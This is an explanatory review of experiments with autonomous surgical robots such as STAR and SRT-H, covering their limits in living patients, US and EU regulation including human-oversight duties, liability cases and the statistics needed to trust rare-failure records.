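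A surgeon can work with an inaccurate instrument by watching its tip and continually correcting its position. A robot with the same error that followed a fixed plan could cut a centimetre from the right place. The operations on pigs are therefore better evidence of how surgeons can compensate for error than of what a humanoid robot could do alone.

Thirteen surgeons moved pegs across a board in a standard training exercise. They took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci Xi, 560 seconds with a humanoid robot and 878 seconds with hand-held instruments. The humanoid's advantage over hand-held instruments may be smaller in practice, because the surgeons had only about five minutes to get used to each method and these instruments had unusual jointed wrists.

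Four people who worked on the pig operations rated the robot's overall readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. They reported overheating, limited strength and reach, and a need for extra vigilance. The team had also covered the robot's arms with gloves to keep them sterile, a method that wouldn't meet the requirements for surgery on people.

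## What have surgical robots done on their own, and what keeps that from patients?

Research robots have stitched intestine together in living pigs, and have clipped and cut the duct and artery of gallbladders taken from dead pigs. In both experiments, people prepared the tissue before the robot did one stage of an operation.

An *ex vivo* test uses tissue removed from a body, while an *in vivo* test is done in a living body. An organ on a bench doesn't breathe, bleed or swell, so a success ex vivo is weaker evidence about patients.

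### Stitching intestine in living pigs

A team at Johns Hopkins University built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to join two cut ends of intestine. A leak from the join, called an anastomosis, is dangerous because bowel contents escape into the abdomen. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) tested STAR in keyhole surgery on four living pigs (*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*).

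People did a lot of preparation before the robot began stitching. A surgeon found a loop of small bowel, cut through it, and hung the two open ends together from the abdominal wall with temporary stitches. The team also fixed fluorescent markers to the corners of the tissue, which an infrared camera could follow even through blood. The robot's stage took about one hour of a procedure that lasted about four.

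STAR then worked in a loop:

1. It followed the markers, waited for the pause between breaths and built a three-dimensional image of the tissue.
2. It planned stitches about 3 mm apart and checked whether its tool would hit the tissue.
3. The operator approved a plan.
4. The robot placed one stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
5. It looked at the markers again. If any had moved more than 3 mm, it suggested making a new plan.

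This fits Level 3 on the surgical scale.

Most of the comparison with surgeons took place on artificial bowel, which a machine moved to imitate breathing. Four surgeons took part, and the results were:

| | STAR | da Vinci | Hand-held keyhole instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins completed | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 1.58 mm | 2.28 mm |
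| Variation in the gap, as a share of the average | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 min | 32 min | 51 min |

STAR needed the fewest second attempts, and its stitch spacing varied the least relative to the average gap. But surgeons using the da Vinci put their stitches much closer together, and their spacing varied slightly less than STAR's in millimetres (a standard deviation of 0.65 mm against 0.80 mm). Saeidi and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the average gap because small gaps naturally vary less. This is reasonable, but without that adjustment STAR's spacing was slightly less consistent than the da Vinci's.

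In the pigs, the operator had to adjust the robot's position for 29 of 86 stitches, or 34%, twice the rate on artificial bowel. The average adjustment was 3.9 mm, more than the planned gap between two stitches, and the largest was 8.2 mm. Saeidi and colleagues list several causes: the pigs differed in size, which affected how well the tool could reach; gas leaked from the abdomen; the tool bent against its port; and swollen tissue sometimes didn't fit into the tool's jaw.

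STAR was also more restricted in the pigs. To protect the animals, the team had a person fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle. The speed limits were lower too.

For comparison, one surgeon did the same join by hand in a fifth pig. The surgeon repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches (43%) and finished in 26 minutes, while STAR averaged 62 minutes. One pig is too few to tell whether STAR's 34% is better than the surgeon's 43%.

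After a week, the team removed the joined pieces of bowel and raised the pressure inside each until it gave way or reached 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held to that limit, while STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. All five had healed with similar inflammation, and Saeidi and colleagues point out that the average pressure matches their earlier results in open surgery. Still, these results are no evidence that the robot's joins were stronger than the surgeon's.

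Axel Krieger, the senior author, went further in Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance*, claiming "significantly better results than humans performing the same procedure." The tests on artificial bowel partly support that claim, but the animal results don't. The headline's "without human guidance" is also hard to reconcile with 29 manual adjustments.

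### Clipping and cutting on the bench

Engineers wrote much of STAR's behaviour as explicit rules and geometry. Krieger's group later tried a robot that learns by imitation. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, which did part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. It ran on a research version of the da Vinci.

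The system has two layers, each a neural network:

- **The upper layer** looks at the camera images and chooses an instruction in words. It produces a task, such as placing the next clip, along with a possible correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me." It also sets a flag for whether the robot needs correcting.
- **The lower layer** receives the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. It turns those words and the images into movements of the arms.

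The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives two reasons for this design. The upper layer can detect when a movement has gone wrong and direct the lower layer to fix it. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it in the same plain language.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues published the training data in *ImitateCholec* (2026). The dataset contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. Each demonstration lasts roughly four seconds and covers one small task. About 5,200 start with an instrument in the wrong place so that the robot can learn to recover.

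According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without clinical roles recorded the demonstrations used to train the Johns Hopkins robot. A surgical resident had trained them, and one of the two made about 94% of the demonstrations. The robot therefore learned mostly from the habits of one person who isn't a surgeon, although Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* describes the training material as videos of surgeons. This may not matter for placing a clip on an exposed tube, but the data contain little of a surgeon's judgement about when to place it.

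The robot had to do 17 tasks in order. It grasped the gallbladder, then clipped and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, one after the other, putting three clips on each. The grasp, six clips and two cuts made up nine of the tasks. In each of the other eight, the instrument simply returned to its starting position so that someone could load a clip or change the tool.

SRT-H finished all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, none of which it had been trained on. It corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, or roughly once every three tasks, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one case the clip applier was heading for both tubes, and the upper layer redirected it to one. In others the robot overshot a tube or failed to grab the gallbladder. Without these corrections, it would probably have finished few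 of the procedures.

Eight successes are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, but they are a real advance on a robot that needed help with a third of its stitches. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the organs were easier to work on than living bowel.

Fierce Biotech reports that the robot was slower than a human at each task, though it moved more smoothly. Krieger told Science Friday, a US radio programme, that the team compared it with one surgeon and ran it slowly so that people could intervene. Its speed in the test is therefore a poor guide to how fast it could work.

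SRT-H did one phase of a gallbladder removal with human help, so ZME Science's headline is wrong about both the "full operation" and the "zero help." The system didn't free the gallbladder from the liver or do the delicate work of exposing the duct and artery. Hansen and colleagues explain that, for the training organs, people first cleared away tissue until both tubes were in plain view. A third robotic arm then held the organ upright and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from running out. The test organs presumably needed much the same preparation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* is more careful and describes the system as working with "only routine help from humans," which included loading clips and swapping tools.

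### Newer experiments

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) has since tested several automated tasks in a living animal. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) reports that an AI-driven robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze, clipped blood vessels and coped with changes in lighting. Clipping a vessel is harder in a living animal than on the bench because the vessel carries blood under pressure. But these were separate manoeuvres, and the account comes from the university's own publicity. Comparing the robot with STAR or SRT-H would require knowing how often it tried each manoeuvre and how often it failed.

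The humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from living pigs in July 2026 don't count as successors to SRT-H, because a surgeon controlled them throughout.

Other groups have returned to benchtop experiments to work on harder movements. *SutureBot* (2025) sets a standard test for robots that must complete a suture from start to finish. It fairly describes SRT-H's tasks as notably less dexterous than suturing. To apply a clip, a robot has to position the applier correctly and close it, while suturing requires it to drive a curved needle through tissue, catch it on the other side and manage a loose thread.

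Several projects from 2026 aim to have robots do the assistant's job instead of the surgeon's. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) trains a robot to follow the thread while a surgeon sews. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one surgeon operated on artificial organs with a robot assistant and with human assistants at three levels of experience. A robot assistant's mistake can still hurt a patient, but the surgeon is already looking at the same tissue and can correct it.

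*AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026), which deals with removing damaged tissue, constrains the robot differently. It splits a single expert demonstration into short skills and sets conditions that must hold before and after each one. The robot can then at least detect when a skill hasn't had its expected effect. The paper also cites a proposal by Ken Goldberg and Gary Guthart to replace the term "supervised autonomy" with "augmented dexterity". The new term suits the recent work, much of which gives the robot a small task inside an operation that a surgeon still runs.

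### What a living patient adds

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares autonomous surgery to autonomous driving, with the instrument as the car and the patient's anatomy as the road, and argues that the anatomy is the main difficulty. Unlike a road, it moves as the patient breathes and changes shape when an instrument presses on it.

STAR had to push its needle through the tissue during the pause between breaths. The tissue stayed still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle took 0.5 seconds. The software that detected the pause was right in 90% of 60 samples from the pigs, so having a person approve each stitch before the needle fires is a sensible precaution. This problem didn't arise in the bench tests of SRT-H. It would be worse in the chest, because the lungs and heart move constantly and the largest blood vessels are close by. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*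 predicts that this will delay autonomy there.

Pulling on soft tissue moves the tissue around it, so a robot's own actions can make its plan out of date. To account for this, STAR checked its markers after every stitch. A 3 mm shift, more than half the width of its jaw, was enough to make the next stitch miss.

A sense of touch would help, but STAR couldn't reliably measure the force between its tool and the tissue. Its force sensor sat outside the body, so it also picked up the force of the port against the tool. Saeidi and colleagues count at least seven unknown forces and torques and only six measurements, so the software couldn't separate the pull of the thread from the push of the abdominal wall. They plan to put a sensor near the tool's tip. They also want one in the jaw to confirm that both layers of bowel are inside before the needle fires, which the operator had to check by eye.

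**Bleeding and smoke**
The SRT-H team added red dye to one scene to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well, although it hadn't trained on anything that looked like that. It could handle the change of colour, but real bleeding also moves and can cover the tubes within seconds. An artery in a dead organ has no pressure behind it, so a badly placed clip might hold in the lab and fail in a patient. SRT-H used clips and scissors, so the test also left out the smoke that fills the view when surgeons use electrical instruments to seal tissue with heat, as they often do.

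Hansen and colleagues left out about 10% of the pig gallbladders because the artery crossed the duct or branched. If the team chose the test organs the same way, the 100% success rate applies only to gallbladders with ordinary anatomy. A hospital must also treat patients whose anatomy differs. A surgeon could operate on them instead, but someone would first have to recognise the unusual anatomy, which may not be visible until the dissection is well under way. The pigs' organs were also healthy, while people usually have a gallbladder removed because it is diseased. Inflammation and scarring can stick the duct, artery and nearby structures together.

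The training data contain little actual surgery. So that they could reuse each organ, the research assistants practised with clips that didn't lock and scissors that didn't fully close, and made a real cut only in the last repetition of each cutting task. With two such tasks and 34 organs, the collection can't contain more than about 68 real cuts. The recovery demonstrations teach the robot what to do when an instrument is in the wrong place, but not when an artery is bleeding, because no artery in the collection bled.

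Better data will be hard to get. *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* identifies training data as an obstacle to live tests. The wider robotics field doesn't offer a quick substitute. *SutureBot* notes that general-purpose systems that fold laundry and assemble boxes learned from more than a million recorded movements, over 50 times as many as Hansen and colleagues collected. Researchers can't cause serious bleeding in patients to collect the missing data. Hospitals could record complications and the instruments' movements as they happen, but the worst complications are rare and each may unfold differently.

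Longer operations also leave more room for failure. If a robot gets each task right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, then:

chance of finishing 17 tasks = p¹⁷

If the robot had a 99% chance of succeeding at each task, it would finish all of them only 84% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would have to fail at fewer than about one task in 1,700. The requirement is much less strict if the robot can recover from its mistakes. SRT-H was deliberately designed to correct small ones, but it couldn't correct a cut through the wrong duct.

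Some of the equipment isn't ready for patients either. SRT-H relied on small cameras mounted on its instruments to judge depth, and ZME Science reports that the cameras are too bulky to pass through surgical ports. STAR's fluorescent markers would be hard to get approved for long-term use in people. Saeidi and colleagues tried software that finds the corners of the bowel without markers, and its errors were small. But they trained it on 25 frames from a 45-second video of artificial bowel and tested it on 25 other frames from the same video. This made the test very easy, since each test frame came less than a second before or after a training frame.

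Most of these difficulties don't arise with bone, which is why robots already cut it in hospitals. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* draws the same contrast between orthopaedic robots and those that work on soft tissue.

### Why a rover's skills don't transfer well

AutoNav can reject any path that comes too close to a rock, even if many of the rejected paths are safe, because Perseverance can usually take another route. The result is a longer drive or an early stop.

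To remove a gallbladder, a surgical robot has to grasp it, pull on it and cut the tubes that hold it, so it can't simply avoid contact. It would never finish if it kept away from everything it was unsure of, but without any limits it might cut a duct that the patient needs. AutoNav can use a rock's height to avoid it without identifying the kind of rock. The surgical robot's main problem is to identify each structure, and a map of shapes isn't enough because two pale tubes of similar width can have the same shape and very different functions.

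SRT-H largely avoided this problem because the person who did the dissection had already identified the two tubes to be cut and exposed only those. Its tasks refer to them as the "left tube," which is typically the duct, and the "right tube," which is typically the artery. In a real operation, the duct that carries bile from the liver to the intestine lies close by, and cutting it by mistake is one of the most feared errors in gallbladder surgery.

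The structure that a surgical robot must avoid damaging may also be hidden. Fat can cover an artery, and the ureter, which carries urine from the kidney, runs beneath a thin membrane near the womb. Perseverance has a similar weakness with soft sand, but hidden structures are normal in the abdomen, while the rover crosses long stretches where it can get most of the information it needs from the shape of the ground.

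A rover's map also stays accurate for longer than a surgical robot's. A boulder that Perseverance drives past should still be in the same place the next day. Drilling is the rover task most like surgery, and people check it more closely than driving.

An even more important difference is that a stopped rover can wait days for its engineers, but a bleeding patient can't. At an illustrative rate of 100 ml a minute, a patient bleeding from an artery would lose a litre in ten minutes, about a fifth of an adult's blood. By then, the robot should have acted or a person should have taken over.

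Whether stopping is safe also depends on the moment. SRT-H can safely pause before it closes a clip, but if it stopped after cutting the artery and a clip then slipped, the delay would cause harm. STAR could wait between stitches while an operator looked at a new plan, but its needle went through in half a second, too fast for anyone to stop it reliably. Designers of a surgical robot therefore need to work out a safe response for each step. Some of those responses require surgical skill, so a robot that can clip an artery but can't control bleeding still needs someone beside it who can stop the bleeding.

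### What more autonomy could offer

The goal is still reasonable despite these obstacles. Skill varies between surgeons and from day to day, and a machine could make good technique more uniform. STAR gives some support for this, since its completion times on artificial bowel had a standard deviation of about 3 minutes, against 33 minutes for surgeons with hand-held instruments. If steadier stitching led to fewer leaks, patients would benefit even if the robot took longer.

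The pig experiment doesn't yet show that STAR's consistency leads to better results, since two of the robot's four joins failed at low pressure. Consistency can also spread mistakes. If one surgeon misjudges a patient's anatomy, the next may not, but every copy of a program may make the same error. A consistent robot is an improvement only if its usual result is good and people can catch the cases it handles badly.

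The argument that robots could widen access to surgery is stronger in principle. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, and many countries have far fewer surgeons per person. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so a robot that safely did even part of that operation could save them a lot of time.

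So far the robots have used more skilled labor, not less. STAR took more than twice as long as the surgeon to join the bowel, and it still needed a surgeon to prepare the tissue, an assistant to clear the thread and an operator to approve its work. The phase SRT-H performs comes after the dissection, which takes much of the skill. A small hospital without a surgeon couldn't use either robot. To widen access, a robot would have to reduce the number of skilled people in the room or let one of them supervise more patients, and no experiment here tested either possibility.

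Autonomy could also help when a remote surgeon loses the connection. A robot with a few reliable skills could finish tying a knot or keep pressure on a vessel until someone local took over. Shanglei Liu, the surgeon who controlled the humanoid robots, suggested using them in rural areas, on battlefields and even in space, according to UC San Diego. Connections in these places may be slow or fail, and a surgeon on Earth couldn't control each movement of an operation on Mars. The current version of STAR couldn't continue without a connection, because it needs an operator's approval. A robot that could only finish its current stitch would still be useful, as long as it was safe to stop afterwards.

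*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that the question has moved from "whether" autonomy is useful to "where." It suggests first automating camera control and holding tissue aside, which take up the surgeon's attention but don't require the robot to decide what to cut. That seems the most promising route into hospitals. A camera that drifts off target is usually easy to correct, and each operation with an automated camera would add recordings of real patients, including some of the bleeding and unusual anatomy missing from pig organs on a bench.

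## Who answers for a surgical robot, and what do the rules require?

A company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a surgical robot. Hospitals then decide which surgeons may operate with it, and if a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide who pays. The rules in the United States and Europe already let some robots do part of an operation by themselves, but those rules were written for machines with a surgeon in charge.

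Mars rovers face nothing comparable. NASA owns Perseverance, operates it and bears the loss if a drive goes wrong. No patient has to consent to the risk, and no outside body licenses the driving software, so NASA oversees the rover through its own internal reviews.

### How a robot reaches the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. Most surgical robots are in class II, as Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*.

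The usual route to market for a class II device is called 510(k). The maker names a device already legally on sale, called a predicate, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

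510(k) clearance can be fairly quick. *FDA Product Code NAY*, a database page covering computer-controlled surgical instruments such as Intuitive's, gives an average of 115 days for clearances since 2021. But a 510(k) can still involve a study of patients. The FDA cleared the Senhance robot mainly on the basis of a study of 150 people having gynaecological operations, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears a new robotic system for use in surgery*.

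The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes a robotically assisted surgical device as "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control." That description fits the da Vinci but not every machine the FDA has cleared. According to FDA product definitions republished by Innolitics, one type of orthopaedic system carries out planned surgical movements "under user supervision." This type is also in class II, under a regulation written for rigid frames that guide probes into the brain.

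Two other routes exist for a device with no suitable predicate:

| Route | What the maker must show | How it might apply to a robot that chose its own cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Difficult with a da Vinci as the predicate; easier once a similar robot is on sale |
| De Novo | The risk is low to moderate, and general rules plus special requirements can control it | Possible for a narrow task with strict limits |
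| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective | Likely if a wrong choice could kill or disable the patient |

No surgical robot that chooses its own cuts is on the market, so the last column is an inference from the legal tests. Software that chose the cut could mistake one duct for another, which a da Vinci can't do because the surgeon identifies all the anatomy. That risk raises a different question of safety, so a 510(k) based on the da Vinci ought to fail.

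In December 2017 the FDA used the De Novo route for the AquaBeam, which removes tissue by itself. The agency also used De Novo for a miniature robot that works inside the abdomen under the surgeon's control. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reports that this robot came with a mandatory training programme. A De Novo grant can therefore reflect either more autonomy or an unusual physical design.

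A device authorized through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones. The first robot to choose its own cuts would face the hardest review, and its competitors could then use the 510(k) route. The special requirements the FDA set for the first robot would therefore matter a great deal.

Granados and colleagues worry about "predicate creep," in which makers add significant features to existing devices while still claiming equivalence. Suppose one model highlights the duct on the screen, the next resists the surgeon's hand near it, the next suggests where to cut, and the last makes the cut once the surgeon agrees. Each change seems modest, but the last model is very different from the first. Simpler instruments are already becoming more capable. SAGES (2025), a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, cites powered staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue.

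As evidence of the danger, Granados and colleagues cite a study of recalled AI devices, which found that many were recent, had poor clinical validation and had come through 510(k). The link to 510(k) is weak evidence, because nearly all AI devices in the United States take that route, so most recalls would involve it even if it were no riskier than the others. The lack of clinical validation is more worrying. Granados and colleagues suggest that more autonomous robots may need to move to class III, which normally requires premarket approval. That seems right for a robot that decides what to cut, but excessive for one that only moves the camera.

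### Software that changes after approval

Retraining a robot's software may make the robot behave differently from the one the FDA reviewed. Makers of most AI devices avoid this by locking the software's learned settings before sale, and a significant change then needs a new review.

Since December 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again, provided they pass the agreed tests.

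As a hypothetical example, a plan might let a company retrain its duct-recognition software on new videos and send the new version to hospitals if it misses no more than 1% of ducts in a fixed set of tests. Letting the software start cutting would be outside the plan, because the device has to keep its intended use.

A new version might do better on average but worse on inflamed tissue, so a good plan would set limits for different kinds of patient too. The law also limits how much predicate creep planned changes can cause, because only the version from before those changes can serve as a predicate for another device.

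Granados and colleagues want standard protocols for software that keeps adapting in use, covering updates, validation tests and patient populations. Change control plans already provide much of this. Beyond those plans, they propose that regulators make spot checks and that makers be required to keep audit trails and run automatic tests for declining performance.

Granados and colleagues also want better reports of what goes wrong. Most reports the FDA receives about surgical robots concern malfunctions, such as broken parts or a faulty image, usually without an injury. The agency warns that reports can be duplicated, incomplete or unverified. If a robot cut the wrong structure without malfunctioning, the incident might not fit any of the usual categories. Granados and colleagues propose new categories for AI, including "model drift," in which software gets worse as patients or equipment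 change.

### What European device rules require

In the European Union, a maker must show that its robot meets the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence. The risk classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III, and robots such as the da Vinci typically fall in IIb.

A surgical robot that chose its own cuts might move up to class III. One classification rule puts a treatment device in that class if it also has a diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. The regulation's example is a defibrillator that automatically determines whether to give a shock. Software that identified an artery and selected where to clip it could arguably fall under the same rule. Class III devices need a clinical investigation, with limited exceptions.

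An international standard, IEC 80601-2-77, also covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. "Essential performance" means the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. The standard is relevant if an arm moves unexpectedly or the power fails during a cut, but it is much less useful for judging whether software can tell a duct from an artery.

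Granados and colleagues call the standard a promising step but argue that the rules lag behind the technology. Regulators treat most soft-tissue robots as ordinary electrical medical equipment, on the grounds that these machines can't be programmed and don't act alone. That reasoning won't apply to robots like SRT-H if companies start to sell them.

### What Article 14 asks of a supervisor

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" AI, including Article 14 on human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to:

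- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risk and the robot's degree of autonomy. It doesn't ban a robot from choosing its cuts or require a person to approve each one. Some of the abilities it calls for are hard to provide in surgery, where nobody can reverse a cut and stopping the robot may leave the patient bleeding. A "safe state" would often have to include a person ready to take over.

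Under Article 26, hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work.

Many of today's robots may fall outside these duties. The Act covers systems that infer how to act from the data they receive, and it isn't meant for software that only follows rules people have written. A da Vinci that copies a surgeon's hand movements, or a machine that mills bone to a fixed plan, might therefore contain no AI for Article 14 to cover.

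The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also narrowed the definition of a "safety component," one of the ways AI inside a product can count as high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or "automation." Autonomous suturing probably wouldn't be exempt, even if its maker described it as automation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, which analysed the political agreement before its formal adoption, the exemption doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health.

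### When the European duties start

The EU AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices such as surgical robots. That is a year later than the original deadline of August 2027. The new deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education is 2 December 2027.

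Medical device makers had asked for more than a delay. Their industry association, MedTech Europe, wanted AI requirements to come only through device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complained that industrial AI had received an exemption and medical devices had not. Makers will therefore have to follow both the AI Act and device law, although the European Commission can limit AI Act duties where device law already offers equal protection.

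Article 14 may still change before it applies to any robot. Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* reports that the EU's health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, said the Commission was moving all the AI rules for medical devices into device law. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, in favour of removing duplicate requirements. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote later that month, before negotiations with national governments.

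Article 14 does not seem to duplicate the Medical Device Regulation, which requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use but has no separate article on what a supervisor must be able to do.

### Who may be liable

Regulators leave many decisions to hospitals and doctors. The FDA checks that makers have training programmes, but it doesn't supervise or accredit surgeons' training, and it generally doesn't regulate how doctors treat their patients. Surgeons use robots on people with cancer, although the FDA has not authorised any surgical robot specifically to treat the disease. The agency bases its clearances for operations such as prostate removal on about 30 days of follow-up.

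That freedom makes more sense when a surgeon controls the robot than when software does, because a surgeon can bring skill and judgement to an operation the maker never tested. Software trained on gallbladder operations can't be expected to do the same.

When a surgeon controls the robot, a patient can sue the surgeon for careless operating, the hospital for poor maintenance or for letting an unprepared surgeon use the machine, and the maker for a defect or an inadequate warning. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a Washington State case, shows how these responsibilities overlap. In 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first such operation without an experienced colleague supervising, and Taylor was much heavier than the patients that Intuitive, the robot's maker, recommended for a surgeon's early cases. Taylor suffered a rectal tear and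 serious complications.

A jury found in Intuitive's favour, but in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jurors should have been told that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital needed the warnings because it had bought the robot and decided who could use it. Intuitive could be liable for failing to warn the hospital even though the robot had only followed the surgeon's hands.

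When the robot works under supervision, a court also has to consider the plan, the registration and whether the surgeon should have stopped the machine. In 1995, ROBODOC, the forerunner of the TSolution One, milled a patient's thigh bone for a hip replacement, and she was left with nerve damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided her case in 2006. The courts did not find the treatment itself negligent, so the case depended on what the surgeon had told her before the operation.

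If an autonomous robot's software made the medical decisions, the robot's maker would seem the natural defendant. Courts haven't had to settle this yet. A new EU product liability directive makes claims against makers easier to bring by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

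In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings, unless the maker broke federal requirements. In 1996, the Court had allowed such claims against the maker of a 510(k) device. Moving autonomous robots to class III would therefore bring stricter review before sale, but it could make their makers harder to sue. An injured patient's lawyers would then have more reason to sue the surgeon and the hospital.

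### What the patient should know

In the ROBODOC case, the German court held that a doctor who uses a new method must tell the patient that it may carry risks nobody yet knows about. The surgeon hadn't done so, but the patient still got no compensation because her injury, nerve damage, was a known risk of hip replacement and she had been warned about it.

A patient would reasonably want to know which part of an operation a robot will do, who can take over from it and how often that person does. The FDA already encourages patients to ask about a surgeon's training and experience with the robot.

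Granados and colleagues propose separate consent for AI in the operation and for later use of the patient's data. A patient could accept help from the software but refuse to let a company train its next model on the recording. They also suggest letting patients change their minds as their care continues. Withdrawing consent would work for a stored recording, but is harder once a company has used it for training. Patients also have to consent to the robot's part in the surgery before the anaesthetic.

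### Can a supervisor take the blame for something they couldn't prevent?

A human supervisor can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone."

Negligence law gives surgeons some protection, because a court asks what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done. No surgeon could reliably have stopped STAR's needle partway through a stitch, so a surgeon should not be liable for failing to do so.

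But the surgeon might be liable for something they did earlier. A surgeon who approved the plan, registered the bone or chose to use the robot that day could have prevented some errors, and an error in the plan can look obvious once everyone knows where the cut went. The surgeon is also easier to identify than a flaw in the software, and the maker holds most of the evidence about the software. Even a surgeon who eventually won could face years of litigation.

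In a well-known example from self-driving cars, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blame fell mainly on her as the car's supervisor, although the company had also failed. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices and its oversight of its drivers. But Vasquez wasn't powerless. She had been streaming a television show, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

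Granados and colleagues propose that AI should offer the surgeon several options, each with its probability of a good outcome, and that the surgeon should select or modify one and carry it out. They argue that this would make liability clearer, and it would show who made the final choice. But they acknowledge that judging an AI's recommendation takes substantial expertise. A surgeon who has a few seconds and can't see why the software rates one option above the others may do little more than approve the software's choice and take responsibility for it.

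The objection is therefore strongest when the surgeon has formal authority but too little time or information to use it. Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring makers to design robots that people can oversee effectively. A court would also need to know what the surgeon saw, what the robot was about to do and how long the surgeon had to respond. Makers could record all three in the audit trails that Granados and colleagues want for adaptive AI.

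## How much evidence would justify less supervision?

People need more evidence before supervising a robot less if its failures would be severe or hard to undo. To show that a surgical robot causes a serious injury in fewer than one operation in 1,000, it would have to complete about 3,000 operations without causing one. Rover engineers have given Perseverance more freedom after far fewer trials, because most of its failures only waste time and other safeguards protect the rover when its software makes a mistake.

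### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of its attempts, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For eight successes in eight trials, this gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

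SRT-H, which clipped and cut the tubes of eight pig gallbladders without a failure, could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 31%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, set *p* to 0.001 and solve for *n*:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

A handy approximation is to divide three by the failure rate, which gives 3,000 trials here.

Counting smaller units of work doesn't help. SRT-H did 17 tasks on each gallbladder, or 136 in all, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 2.2% for its failure rate per task. At that rate, the robot would fail to complete 31% of 17-task runs, the same result as before.

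The answer depends on how much confidence people want. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) describes a measure called assurance, which sets the reliability and the confidence to the same number. Eight successes give an assurance of about 81%, meaning 81% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 81% of the time. That might be enough to continue laboratory tests, but not to let a robot cut an artery unsupervised.

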